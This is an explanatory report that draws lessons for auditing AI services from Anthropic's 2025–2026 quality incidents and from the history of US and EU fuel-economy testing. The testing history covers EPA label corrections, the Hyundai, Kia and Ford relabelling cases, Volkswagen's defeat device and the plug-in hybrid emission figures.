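These audits help less when a deployer buys a private model directly from its developer, because the service being tested is then the only reference. An auditor can still compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, but only if the auditor collected those before anything went wrong.

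Anthropic has twice published accounts of its service getting worse. Three faults overlapped in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), which quotes the company's analysis, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfiguration corrupted some output from another group of servers, and a fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for the chips affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on several makes of chip, and the symptoms varied between them, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. The incident notice on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

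The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this, but the faults affected customers whether or not anybody intended them.

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool, Claude Code, from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program seem frozen. It told users about the change and let them reverse it, but most kept the new default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which could leave Claude without its reasons for making a change. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words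 unless the task needed more, which made the code worse. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

Users noticed the drop in quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Complaints alone can't establish how much quality fell, because satisfied users rarely write in. However, Anthropic confirmed the problems and said that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations had reproduced them at first.

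Even the right test can miss a small decline. Broader evaluations eventually showed a 3% drop from the instruction about length. If the insurer tests its system on 500 new questions each month and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, the fall could easily be due to chance, because the difference between two such results has a standard error of about two percentage points. The insurer could detect a real decline of that size more reliably by using the same questions every time or by asking several thousand.

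### Speed and availability at busy times

A host can run the advertised model and still be too slow. Its chips process many requests together, and once they are fully busy, each extra user slows the others down. If a group of machines can produce 5,000 tokens a second in total, 50 simultaneous users get 100 tokens a second each and 200 users get 25. A 1,000-token summary then takes 40 seconds instead of 10. The host can also delay or reject new requests, or limit the length of answers, which may cut off a summary before it reaches the latest operation.

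Outsiders can observe outages more easily than slowness. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a record kept by the monitoring company Pulsetic, covers an incident on 3 September 2026 that affected Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. It lasted 2 hours and 57 minutes, most of the working morning on the US east coast, and user reports peaked at 185 an hour. If every request had failed, this incident alone would have reduced availability for the month to 99.6%. But many requests may have succeeded, and the record repeats Anthropic's notices rather than counting failed requests.

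Monthly availability also gives little information about when a service fails. Three hours of errors would barely affect the insurer on a Sunday night but could leave 200 adjusters without summaries on a weekday. To measure how the service performs when all 200 use it at once, a tester has to send that many requests together and record how long each answer takes and how many fail, as standard speed benchmarks do under fixed rules.

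### What a developer's own figure can tell a deployer

A score measured on the developer's own machines shows what the model can do when it runs as the developer intended. Buyers can use it to compare models, provided the developers tested them in the same way, and to check whether a host delivers the same performance. If a model scores 92% on the developer's service and 84% on the same questions through a reseller, with enough questions to rule out chance, the insurer has good reason to ask the reseller what it changed.

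The insurer can't infer from the figure what another host will deliver, or even what the developer's other products will. The problems of spring 2026 didn't affect Anthropic's programming interface, so a score measured through it in February would have remained accurate in April. But customers using Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's office application, were getting worse results from the same models.

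A published figure should therefore come with the load profile, date, endpoint, numerical precision and settings, and enough sample questions for a deployer to repeat part of the test. The deployer would also need to know when any of these changed. Unless the contract requires the host to announce changes, the deployer has to keep rerunning the test.

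## Why did the US fuel-economy label overstate mileage, and how was it corrected?

Since the 1970s, new cars in the United States have carried a label showing their fuel economy in miles per gallon (mpg), measured by the same procedure for every manufacturer. For decades the figure was higher than most drivers achieved, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based it on laboratory tests that were gentler than American driving. EPA first subtracted a fixed percentage from every result and later added harsher tests. Neither change corrected labels based on bad data from manufacturers, which Hyundai, Kia and Ford later supplied.

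### Two mild tests

EPA dates the label to 1974. The label's city figure came from the Federal Test Procedure, which regulators had designed to measure exhaust pollution. Its speeds imitate a mid-1960s commute in Los Angeles. The car starts cold and covers 11 miles in 31 minutes, with 23 stops and a top speed of about 56 mph. EPA created the highway test in 1974, when the national speed limit was 55 mph. In that test, the car covers 10 miles without stopping, at an average of 48 mph and a top speed of 60 mph.

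EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) describes several ways in which both tests overstated mileage. Neither test included acceleration above 3.3 mph per second, a rate that takes a car from 0 to 60 mph in 18 seconds. Drivers already accelerated harder than that in the 1970s, but the laboratory rollers of the time could not handle it. Laboratories also ran the tests at about 75°F, close to the best temperature for fuel economy, with the air conditioning and heater off.

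The tests also became less representative as driving changed. Speed limits rose, and more cars had air conditioning. By the mid-2000s, about 28% of the miles in EPA's driving studies were driven above 60 mph, faster than either test went. Only about a fifth of American driving took place between 70 and 80°F.

The label overstated mileage most for hybrid cars, which gained the most from the tests' mild conditions. Many hybrids save fuel by switching the engine off at stops, but in winter the engine has to keep running to supply the heater. Hybrids also recover energy when they brake, but they recover less in the hard braking of real traffic than in the gentle braking of the tests.

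### The flat discount of 1984

EPA's *Fuel Economy of Motor Vehicles* (1984) made the first correction. From model year 1985, manufacturers had to multiply the city result by 0.90 and the highway result by 0.78 before printing them on the label. EPA derived these factors from more than 40,000 records of mileage in actual use, weighted to match the mix of technologies it expected in 1985. The Department of Energy separately calculated similar factors of 0.87 and 0.76, using a forecast of the 1987 fleet.

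The same rule put the highway figure back on the label. EPA had printed both the city and highway figures until 1978, then dropped the highway figure and renamed the city figure the "EPA estimate" until it could deal with the overstatement. Manufacturers kept advertising the highway figure, which exceeded drivers' real mileage outside cities by more than 20% on average.

General Motors objected that its customers already achieved the EPA estimate. EPA agreed that this was roughly true but called it a coincidence, since the estimate came from the city test and the customers' mileage included highway driving. Volkswagen argued that a uniform discount was unfair to cars like its own, which it said lost less mileage on the road. EPA accepted that manufacturers might differ, but it didn't have the data to give each one its own factor. It added that a company could earn a favourable factor and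 then change how it designed or tested its cars.

Reducing every rating by the same percentage can correct the average error without changing how the cars rank. If two cars both score 40 mpg on the highway test, both labels will show 31 mpg, even if one car uses far more fuel than the other at 75 mph. Halving every advertised context window would have the same weakness, because models with equal windows differ widely in how well they use them.

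The White House budget office wanted buyers to know how much mileage varies between drivers. EPA found that roughly three quarters of drivers got mileage within about 15% of the estimate, and it required manufacturers to print that range on the label.

### Five tests

The 1984 factors remained in use for more than twenty years. In 2005, Congress ordered EPA to account for higher speeds, faster acceleration, air conditioning and temperature. EPA's *Response to Comments* (2006) reports that more than 2,800 members of the public commented on the agency's proposal, including one who accused it of "hoodwinking" consumers for years. The American Automobile Association supported the change with high-speed tests it had commissioned of popular models and road mileage it had collected from more than 40 vehicles.

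From model year 2008, EPA based the label on five tests instead of two. EPA (2007) describes them in a fact sheet:

| Test | Top speed (mph) | Hardest acceleration (mph per second) | Temperature | Air conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 56 | 3.3 | about 75°F | Off |
| Highway | 60 | 3.2 | about 75°F | Off |
| High speed | 80 | 8.5 | about 75°F | Off |
| Air conditioning | 55 | 5.1 | 95°F | On |
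| Cold city | 56 | 3.3 | 20°F | Off |

The three additional tests were also created to control pollution. EPA had introduced them in the 1990s after finding that manufacturers often designed emission controls for the conditions of the city test and neglected other kinds of driving. Manufacturers were therefore already running the tests on some of their cars.

EPA weighted the five results by how often Americans drive in each set of conditions, using one formula for city driving and another for highway driving. It then lowered the estimates by a further 9.5% to account for factors a laboratory can't easily reproduce, such as hills, wind, snow and underinflated tyres.

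Those weights required judgement, and some changed during the consultation. EPA had assumed that a warmed-up car's fuel use rises in a straight line as the temperature falls. After Honda questioned its assumptions, EPA looked at cars tested at 20, 50 and 75°F, found that the relationship was curved, and cut the weight on driving at 20°F from 0.30 to 0.18. New data from Atlanta also showed longer trips than EPA had assumed, so EPA gave less weight to the fuel a car burns in starting up.

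Honda objected more broadly that EPA had not validated the formulas on individual cars. It also argued that the new tests were so extreme that using them to estimate ordinary driving could be less accurate than applying the same reduction to every car. EPA replied that Honda had supplied no data to support this, and that a test at 20°F plus one at 75°F gives a better estimate of fuel use at 50°F than the warm test alone. EPA has the stronger argument, though it conceded that no formula fits every vehicle exactly.

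The new method lowered city figures by about 12% on average and highway figures by about 8%. City figures for most hybrids fell by 20% to 30%, a difference the flat discount did not account for.

### The equation

Some manufacturers needed time to build or modify laboratories for the extra tests. For model years 2008 to 2010, EPA let them estimate the five-test result from the two old tests. It had worked out five-test figures for 615 recent vehicles and fitted a curve through them, which gives this equation:

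label mpg = 1 ÷ (intercept + slope ÷ test mpg)

For city driving, the intercept was 0.003259 and the slope 1.1805. For highway driving, they were 0.001376 and 1.3466.

The equation is easier to follow in gallons per mile, the unit used inside the brackets. For city driving, it adds 18% to the fuel a car burned per mile in the test, then adds a fixed third of a gallon per 100 miles. The fixed amount lowers the mpg of economical cars by a larger percentage. A truck that gets 15 mpg in the city test drops to 12.2, a cut of 19%, while a hybrid that gets 60 drops to 43.6, a cut of 27%. But the equation still gives all cars with the same test result the same estimate.

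A car that gets 30 mpg in the city test and 40 in the highway test would be labeled 27 city (30 × 0.90) and 31 highway (40 × 0.78 = 31.2) under the 1984 factors. Under the 2008 equations, the figures are 23.5 city, from 1 ÷ (0.003259 + 1.1805 ÷ 30), and 28.5 highway, from 1 ÷ (0.001376 + 1.3466 ÷ 40).

EPA later updated the coefficients for model year 2017, replacing data from 2004 to 2006 with tests of 2011 to 2016 vehicles, according to its *Basic Information on Fuel Economy Labeling*. *Calculation of fuel economy and CO2 emission values for labeling*, in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists the values in force in June 2026 as 0.004091 and 1.1601 for the city and 0.003191 and 1.2945 for the highway.

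| Figures for the same car | City mpg | Highway mpg | Combined mpg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | 30 | 40 | 33.8 |
| 1984 factors | 27 | 31.2 | 28.7 |
| 2008 equation | 23.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 |
| Current equation | 23.4 | 28.1 | 25.3 |

The combined figure assumes 55% city and 45% highway driving and averages gallons per mile rather than miles per gallon. After rounding, the highway figure on the label would have fallen from 31 to 29 to 28 mpg for the same car.

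Changes like these can mislead shoppers who compare labels from different years. The Cars.com article *EPA Recalculates MPG Ratings for 2017* describes a shopper who noticed that the Volkswagen Passat's highway figure had dropped 4 mpg in one model year. EPA says the new calculations lowered figures by at most 2 mpg, and changes to tyres or gear shifting can also affect a new model's result. EPA recalculated the 2011 to 2016 figures on its website so that buyers could compare them fairly with newer ones. Published AI scores would also need to be recalculated whenever someone revised the test.

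Since model year 2011, a manufacturer has had to run all five tests on a representative of each group of similar vehicles before using the equation. It may use the equation for the city label if the five-test city figure is at least 96% of the equation's figure. The threshold for the highway label is 95%. The 30-mpg car would need at least 22.5 mpg from the five tests to keep its 23.5-mpg label. This rule saves a lot of testing, but it slightly favours manufacturers, who can use the equation when its figure is a few percent higher and the five tests when they give a better figure.

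Manufacturers of electric cars can still use a flat discount. Instead of running the five tests, they can multiply the range and fuel economy from the two old tests by 0.7, so a car that travels 400 miles in the laboratory is labeled at 280 miles. They can also ask the EPA to approve a different factor based on data from their customers' cars, collected from several drivers over representative routes.

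### Why one car has two official figures

The government still counts the car in the example as a 33.8-mpg car when it checks whether the manufacturer meets the Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards, which set a minimum average for the vehicles each company sells. For this purpose, regulators use the two old tests without the label's discounts, although EPA (2026) says that those tests "no longer accurately reflect real-world driving." If the current label is accurate, the car burns 34% more fuel on the road than its compliance figure implies, or 593 gallons instead of 444 over 15,000 miles.

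The immediate reason is that the law requires regulators to measure passenger cars for the fleet standards with the procedures in place in 1975, or others that give comparable results. DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to the regulations, says the old tests represented real driving reasonably well when the standards began.

Regulators also have a practical reason to keep the older tests. If they switched to the five tests without changing the required averages, the standards would become much stricter. They could lower the averages to compensate, but no single conversion would suit every manufacturer, since the harsher tests reduce some cars' measured mileage more than others'. Even small changes to the test raise this problem. When EPA introduced a new test fuel, EPA (2020) proposed adjusting the results to keep the standards equally strict.

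Using one mileage figure for the label and another for the fleet standards is confusing, but it made the label easier to correct. EPA could lower the figure buyers see without putting any manufacturer in breach of the standards. Similarly, an AI test score published only for buyers would be easier to revise than a minimum score set in law, because a legal minimum would give developers a strong reason to resist any later attempt to make the test harder.

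### Manufacturers test their own cars

US car manufacturers self-certify their vehicles' fuel economy. They test the best-selling version in each group of similar vehicles at their own laboratories and declare the results. As a check, EPA repeated about 10% to 15% of the tests at its laboratory in Michigan, according to its 2007 fact sheet.

Until the mid-1980s, EPA also approved every label figure before a manufacturer could use it. The 1984 rule replaced this approval with audits. The Environmental Policy Institute warned that the penalties were too weak to stop companies from inflating their figures. EPA answered that a company caught with wrong figures would have to relabel its unsold cars, and that the cost would be enough to deter inflated figures.

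The Hyundai and Kia case involved a measurement that manufacturers make before the laboratory test. A car on rollers doesn't push through air, so the laboratory sets the rollers to imitate the resistance the car would meet on a road. To measure this resistance in a coastdown test, the manufacturer drives the car up to speed on a track, puts it in neutral and records how quickly it slows down. If the manufacturer understates the resistance, every laboratory test will overstate the car's mileage, however carefully the staff run it. An auditor who repeats only the laboratory test with the manufacturer's settings will get the same wrong result.

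Owners complained to EPA about Hyundai's mileage, and the agency's own tests of a 2012 Elantra did not match the company's data. In November 2012, Hyundai and Kia lowered the mileage figures for about 900,000 cars from model years 2011 to 2013. Most figures dropped by 1 or 2 mpg, but the Kia Soul's highway figure dropped by 6. The companies blamed procedural errors in their coastdown tests in South Korea and repaid owners for the extra fuel, plus 15%.

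In 2014, the US government alleged that Hyundai and Kia had chosen favourable results from many tests instead of averaging them. The companies settled without admitting liability. They paid a civil penalty of $100 million, then the largest under the Clean Air Act, and gave up emission credits worth more than $200 million. They also agreed to spend about $50 million on preventing a repeat. The penalty and lost credits came to about $250 for each of the nearly 1.2 million cars in the case.

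Ford first labelled its C-Max Hybrid at 47 mpg without testing it for the label, because the rules let cars with the same engine, transmission and weight class share a result. It used the result from its Fusion Hybrid, a lower car with less air resistance. EPA said Ford had followed the rules, but in August 2013 the company cut the combined figure to 43 mpg and offered buyers $550 each. The regulations already allowed manufacturers to lower a figure they considered unrepresentative, so Ford could have used a lower figure from the start.

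In June 2014, Ford found that it had also miscalculated the resistance settings for several models. The C-Max's rating fell again, to 40 mpg. Loew, in *EPA Announces It Will Release New Guidelines on Vehicle MPG Ratings*, lists versions of the Fiesta, Fusion and Lincoln MKZ among the other affected models, and notes that Mercedes and Mini also had to correct labels that year. Ford paid the owners of about 200,000 vehicles between $125 and $1,050 each. EPA did not fine Ford. In 2022, Ford paid $19.2 million to settle claims by state attorneys general about how it had advertised the C-Max's mileage and the payload of some pickup trucks.

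EPA responded to these cases in February 2015 by tightening the procedure with new guidelines on how manufacturers should prepare and break in vehicles before testing. A laboratory test can be highly repeatable and still give a wrong figure if the rules leave the preparation to the manufacturer.

### How close is the label to the road?

The average label is probably close to the average driver's mileage, and certainly much closer than the compliance figure is. When EPA set the 9.5% discount in 2006, it used the Federal Highway Administration's estimates of American vehicles' on-road mileage. It also found that its new figures for hybrids fell within the range of other organisations' road estimates.

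Much of this evidence is now about twenty years old. EPA promised in 2006 to re-examine the method every few years, but the 2017 update changed only the vehicle data, not the assumptions about driving behaviour and climate. If Americans now drive faster than they did in the early 2000s, the label will somewhat overstate mileage.

EPA's annual report can't independently confirm the label's accuracy, because its "estimated real-world" average of 27.2 mpg for model year 2024 comes from the same laboratory method. The main difference is that the report assumes 57% highway driving, which EPA considers more realistic than the label's 45%. The car in the example would get 25.9 mpg by the report's method, compared with 25.3 on the label.

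Individual drivers can still get mileage well above or below the estimate. The labels introduced in 2008 gave an expected range of 17% either side of the estimate, so the label for a car rated at 23 mpg in the city would show 19 to 27 mpg. An owner who gets 21 mpg can't tell whether the label is wrong or a hilly commute lowered the mileage. This is one reason owners have trouble proving an error of 1 or 2 mpg, the size of most of Hyundai's and Kia's errors.

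A group of owners can detect much smaller errors than one owner can. If three quarters of drivers are within 15% of the label, as EPA found in the 1980s, and their results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 13%, or 4 mpg for a car rated at 30. The average of 100 randomly chosen owners would have a standard error of only 0.4 mpg, small enough to reveal an error of 2 mpg. Owners who send in complaints are not a random sample, so a regulator would have to choose the cars itself or collect data from all of them. EPA pointed out in 2006 that it could use mileage records alone to check whether the label was accurate, but to decide which part of the formula to change, it would also need to know how, where and in what weather people had driven.

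## Why did the gap between test and road grow in Europe?

In 2001, new cars in the European Union emitted 4% more carbon dioxide (CO2) on the road than in the official test. In 2016, they emitted about 37% more. The gap in fuel use is the same, because a car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns. The test hardly changed in those years, but taxes and climate rules gave manufacturers more and more reason to get low results, and the test's tolerances allowed them to. A stricter test has closed much of the gap for ordinary cars since 2017. For plug-in hybrids, the official figure also depends on the share of driving that regulators assume is electric, and they assumed far too high a share.

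### A gentle test with wide tolerances

The old test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), put a car on laboratory rollers for about 20 minutes. The car covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h and stood still for almost a quarter of the time. In the city part, it took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. It held the test's top speed of 120 km/h for about ten seconds.

The gap could grow because manufacturers had a lot of freedom in how they prepared the car and ran the test, and they could use more of it each year. The test was also gentle, which explains why there was a gap but not why it grew.

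Manufacturers could test a car without heavy optional extras and with the lights and air conditioning off. The rules sorted cars into weight classes more than 100 kg wide, so removing a few kilograms could move a car into a lighter class and reduce the load on the rollers. For the coastdown test, which sets the rollers' resistance, a manufacturer could choose low-resistance tyres, pump them up hard and use a very smooth track. The laboratory could be anywhere between 20 and 30°C, and a warm engine wastes less fuel. The car could also start with a full battery and run it down during the test, using energy that wasn't counted in the result. The manufacturer could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the one it had measured.

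Small advantages like these compound. If each of six tolerances lowered a car's official figure by 4%, together they would lower it by 22% (0.96⁶ = 0.78). If the figure would otherwise have matched real-world driving, the gap would then be 28% (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28).

### What a low figure was worth

The figures of 4% and 37% come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, a June 2026 report by Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that argues for stricter standards. For these years they used records from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel purchases. After cleaning, the data covered about 302,000 cars.

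A low official CO2 figure was already useful to European carmakers in 2001, because they had promised in 1998 to cut emissions voluntarily. The United Kingdom began taxing company cars by their official CO2 emissions in 2002, and other countries followed with taxes on purchase or ownership. Many of these taxes rose in steps, so a single gram could move a car into a lower tax band. In 2009, the EU adopted binding limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The fine is now €95 per gram over the limit for every car sold, according to *Good on Paper* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl. A company that sells a million cars a year and is at least a gram over its limit would save €95 million by lowering its official average by one gram.

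The gap grew faster after the limits arrived. According to ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024), an earlier report in the same series, cars built in 2009 officially emitted 146 grams per kilometre but emitted 172 on the road, a gap of 18%. The gap had widened by about 14 percentage points in the eight years to 2009, then widened by another 19 in the next seven.

This timing is consistent with incentives driving the growth, but doesn't prove that they did. Some of the growth probably came from real improvements that happened to suit the test. Systems that switch the engine off at stops save more fuel in the test, where the car stands still for nearly a quarter of the time, than on a motorway. Small turbocharged engines are efficient at the light loads of the NEDC but less efficient when drivers accelerate hard. Neither technology relies on a test tolerance, although manufacturers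 had more reason to fit such technology when it lowered the official figure.

The climate rules achieved much less than official figures indicated. Between 2009 and 2020, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 26%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 12%. Buyers also paid more for fuel than they expected, and governments collected less from CO2-based taxes.

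The ICCT's earlier reports put the gap higher. Its 2017 report gave 9% for 2001 and 42% for 2016, combining many sources, including leasing companies' records, whereas Spritmonitor.de covers mostly private cars. Company cars make up around 60% of new registrations in Europe, and their gap is about 8 points larger on average, perhaps because their drivers often don't pay for the fuel. If private cars had a gap of 37% in 2016 and company cars 45%, the average for all new cars would be about 42%. The same adjustment raises the 2001 figure from 4% to about 9%, so ownership could explain nearly all of the difference between the two sets of estimates.

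It can't explain a smaller discrepancy in the later figures. The ICCT's 2024 report gave a gap of 14% for 2022 under the new test, while Díaz and colleagues give 11% to 12%, although both used data from Spritmonitor.de. Díaz and colleagues changed the rules for removing implausible records and the factors for converting fuel into CO2 to match those used by the European Commission's researchers. Those changes may account for the difference of two or three percentage points.

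### Volkswagen's defeat device

A car tested with carefully chosen tyres and a full battery would run the same way on a road under the same conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, had software that recognised an official test from signs such as the speed pattern and the position of the steering wheel, and ran the exhaust cleaning fully only during the test. This software was a defeat device, which both EU and US law prohibited. It concealed emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, so it does not explain the gap in fuel use and CO2.

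The ICCT helped to expose the gap by commissioning West Virginia University in 2013 to test three diesel cars in the United States with portable analysers connected to the exhaust. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the routes for the Volkswagens' results. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them in a laboratory.

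Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and still found high emissions on the road. The company admitted to the software in September 2015, after US regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the same cars outside the test conditions the software was written to detect. Repeating the official test more carefully would not have revealed the software, because it would have detected the test every time.

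The boundary between optimisation and circumvention was not always so clear. Several manufacturers reduced exhaust cleaning in cold or hot weather and said this protected the engine. Some software cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15 and 33°C, a range that included every laboratory temperature the NEDC permitted. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this software was a defeat device and that protecting the engine could justify it only in narrow circumstances.

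Since 2017, the EU has also required a road test with portable analysers for new models. The test limits nitrogen oxides and soot particles but not CO2, and the official CO2 figure still comes from a laboratory.

### What the new test changed

The Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the NEDC in September 2017. The new test is longer, is driven at higher speeds, and removes many of the old tolerances.

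| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23 km |
| Average speed | 34 km/h | 47 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | 23°C, with a correction to 14°C in the EU |
| Energy taken from the battery | Ignored | Added to the result |
| Optional equipment | Ignored | Included in the car's own figure |

The new test made official figures much more realistic. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 30% against NEDC figures and about 8% against WLTP figures.

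The European Commission had expected some gap to remain. According to its *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), it had assumed that WLTP figures would be 21% higher than NEDC figures for the same cars. Since the gap under NEDC was about 40%, this implied a gap of about 16% under WLTP (1.40 ÷ 1.21 = 1.16).

For a time, the change of test gave manufacturers a reason to report high emissions. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from 2021 levels under the WLTP, so a higher starting figure would have made a company's target easier to meet. In 2018, the Commission found signs that some manufacturers were declaring higher emissions than they had measured. The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured values. Any rule that required AI developers to improve on their own first score would similarly tempt them to understate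 that score.

### Fuel meters in eight million cars

Since 2021, all new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry an on-board meter that records lifetime fuel use and mileage. Garages and inspectors read the meters when a car comes in, if the owner consents, and some cars send the data wirelessly. This in-service monitoring no longer depends on drivers who choose to keep records.

Díaz and colleagues started with 12.5 million records of cars registered between 2021 and 2023. They removed incomplete and implausible records and kept only the latest for each car, which left 7.8 million. Combustion cars registered in 2021, including hybrids that don't plug in, emitted 18% more than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more.

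The one-point rise in the gap is less certain than the gap's size. The sample covers about 42% of the relevant cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, because newer cars have been to a garage fewer times. Díaz and colleagues weighted the sample to match actual sales. Without the weighting, the 2023 gap would be nearly 23%.

The gap also varied by brand, averaging 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat over the three years. At those averages, a Renault rated at 5.0 litres per 100 km would use 6.3 on the road, slightly more than the 6.2 used by a Toyota rated at 5.7. A uniform correction, like the one the United States adopted in 1984, would still make the Renault look more economical.

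Three sources give different gaps for combustion cars registered in 2021:

| Source | Gap | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' records, analysed by Díaz and colleagues | About 11% | About 5,200 cars in Germany |
| Fuel meters, analysed by Díaz and colleagues | 18% | About 42% of EU registrations |
| Fuel meters, in the Commission's first report | 21% | About 6% of EU registrations |

The European Commission's higher figure probably reflects its early sample. Few manufacturers had sent much data, and Ford's German company and Mercedes together supplied 43% of the cars. The petrol and diesel cars in the sample were also heavier than average, and the Commission found a larger gap in heavy cars.

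Whether cars are privately or company owned explains part of the difference between drivers' records and the meters. If the gap were 11% for private cars and 19% for company cars, the average for all new cars would be about 16%, leaving two points unexplained.

When the ICCT published its 14% figure in 2024, the manufacturers' association ACEA objected that drivers' records were "not fully representative", according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. ACEA said the meters were the only official source and had not yet collected enough data to show a trend. It was right about the drivers' records, but the meters have since shown a larger gap.

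### The assumption inside the plug-in hybrid's figure

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from a socket and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. The WLTP measures the car in both modes, then combines the results using a utility factor, the share of driving that regulators assume takes place mainly on the battery:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 on battery + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 on fuel

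Suppose a car emits 150 g/km on fuel and nothing on electricity. If regulators assume that 80% of its driving is electric, its official figure is 30 g/km (0.2 × 150). If only 25% is electric, it emits 112.5 g/km (0.75 × 150), which is 275% above the official figure. The official figure would be wrong even if both laboratory measurements were perfect.

An overall AI score can go wrong in the same way. A model that answers 98% of questions correctly on short files and 60% on long ones would score 94% if the tester assumed that a tenth of files were long. An insurer that asks half its questions about long files would get 79% correct answers.

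The meters showed an error of about this size. Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 265% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023, when the average car emitted five times its official figure. The gap has since widened again. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed European Environment Agency (EEA) data that extend to cars registered in 2024. Its *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports emissions of 145 g/km on the road against 24 in the test.

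Despite their large percentage gap, plug-in hybrids emitted 14% less than combustion cars, which averaged 169 g/km, according to T&E's figures. The gap is so large partly because their official figure is so small. In the Commission's first report, plug-in hybrids exceeded their official figures by 100 g/km and combustion cars by 32 g/km, a ratio of about three to one, although the percentage gaps were 252% and 21%.

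Owners charge plug-in hybrids less than regulators assumed, but the cars themselves also contribute to the gap. In a 2026 brief published by Fraunhofer ISI, a German research institute, Plötz and colleagues examined meter data from about a million plug-in hybrids. The cars covered only about a quarter of their distance with the engine off. Even in battery mode they burned 2.8 litres per 100 km (about 65 g/km of CO2), because the engine often started to help the electric motor. According to the brief, more frequent charging could not bring the average below that level.

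The gap can also grow without any change in how people drive. Regulators assume a higher electric share for cars with a longer electric range. Under the original formula, extending the example car's range from 60 to 80 km would raise the assumed share from about 80% to 87% and lower the official figure from 30 to about 20 g/km. If the owner made the same trips and charged no more often, real emissions might hardly change. This helps explain why official emissions fell from 28 to 24 g/km between the 2023 and 2024 cars in T&E's analysis while real emissions rose from 138 to 145 g/km.

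### Correcting the assumption, and the freeze

The EU decided in 2023 to lower the assumed electric share in two steps. The formula for this share divides a car's electric range by a fixed scaling distance, so a larger scaling distance gives a lower share. The first step raised this distance from 800 to 2,200 km, so a car with a range of 60 km now gets the share that a car with a range of 22 km used to get. The second step would raise it to 4,260 km.

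| Rule | Scaling distance | Assumed electric share at 60 km range | Official figure for the example car | Average gap for real plug-in hybrids, from Fraunhofer ISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | About 80% | 30 g/km | Over 300% |
| 2025 and 2026 | 2,200 km | About 50% | About 75 g/km | About 100% |
| Planned from 2027 | 4,260 km | About 30% | About 105 g/km | About 40% |

The second step would nearly correct the figure for the example car, but real plug-in hybrids would still have a gap of about 40%, because they burn more fuel in battery mode than the test indicates. Fraunhofer ISI's brief estimates that the scaling distance would have to be about 7,200 km to reduce the gap to the 20% typical of combustion cars.

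The second step was due to start on 29 November 2026. In a letter dated 2 March, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026), the car and supplier industries had asked the Commission's president to stop it. On 28 November, the Commission proposed to keep the 2025 formula until the end of 2029 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reports that the change would apply retroactively from 29 November and that member states and the European Parliament could still object. From 2030, the Commission plans to regularly update the formula with data from real driving. LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of the member states' committee vote.

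The Commission said it wanted "to maintain continuity and consistency", according to Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*. Manufacturers plan models years ahead, but the second step had been law since 2023, so they knew it was coming. They had also adapted to the first step. T&E's *Still smoking* found that longer electric range in upgraded models offset three quarters of the rise in official emissions that the first step caused. The 80-km condition rewards larger batteries, but a longer range doesn't guarantee that owners will charge their cars, and meter readings already show that the 2025 formula assumes too much electric driving.

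The freeze could save manufacturers a lot of money. A car with an 80-km range that emits 150 g/km on fuel has an official figure of about 60 g/km under the 2025 formula, and would have about 90 under the planned one. The 30-gram difference would save a manufacturer over its emissions limit about €2,850 per car in fines. The United States has separate figures for its label and its fleet standards, but the EU uses the same CO2 figure to inform buyers and to determine fines, which gives manufacturers a strong financial reason to oppose a more accurate one.

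### Correcting for a growing gap

EU law also requires the Commission to assess, by 2026, whether it could apply a broader remedy from 2030, using the meters to adjust each manufacturer's emissions if that manufacturer's gap grows. In June 2026, Díaz and colleagues wrote that the Commission still had to complete this assessment, and argued that the adjustment could begin in 2027.

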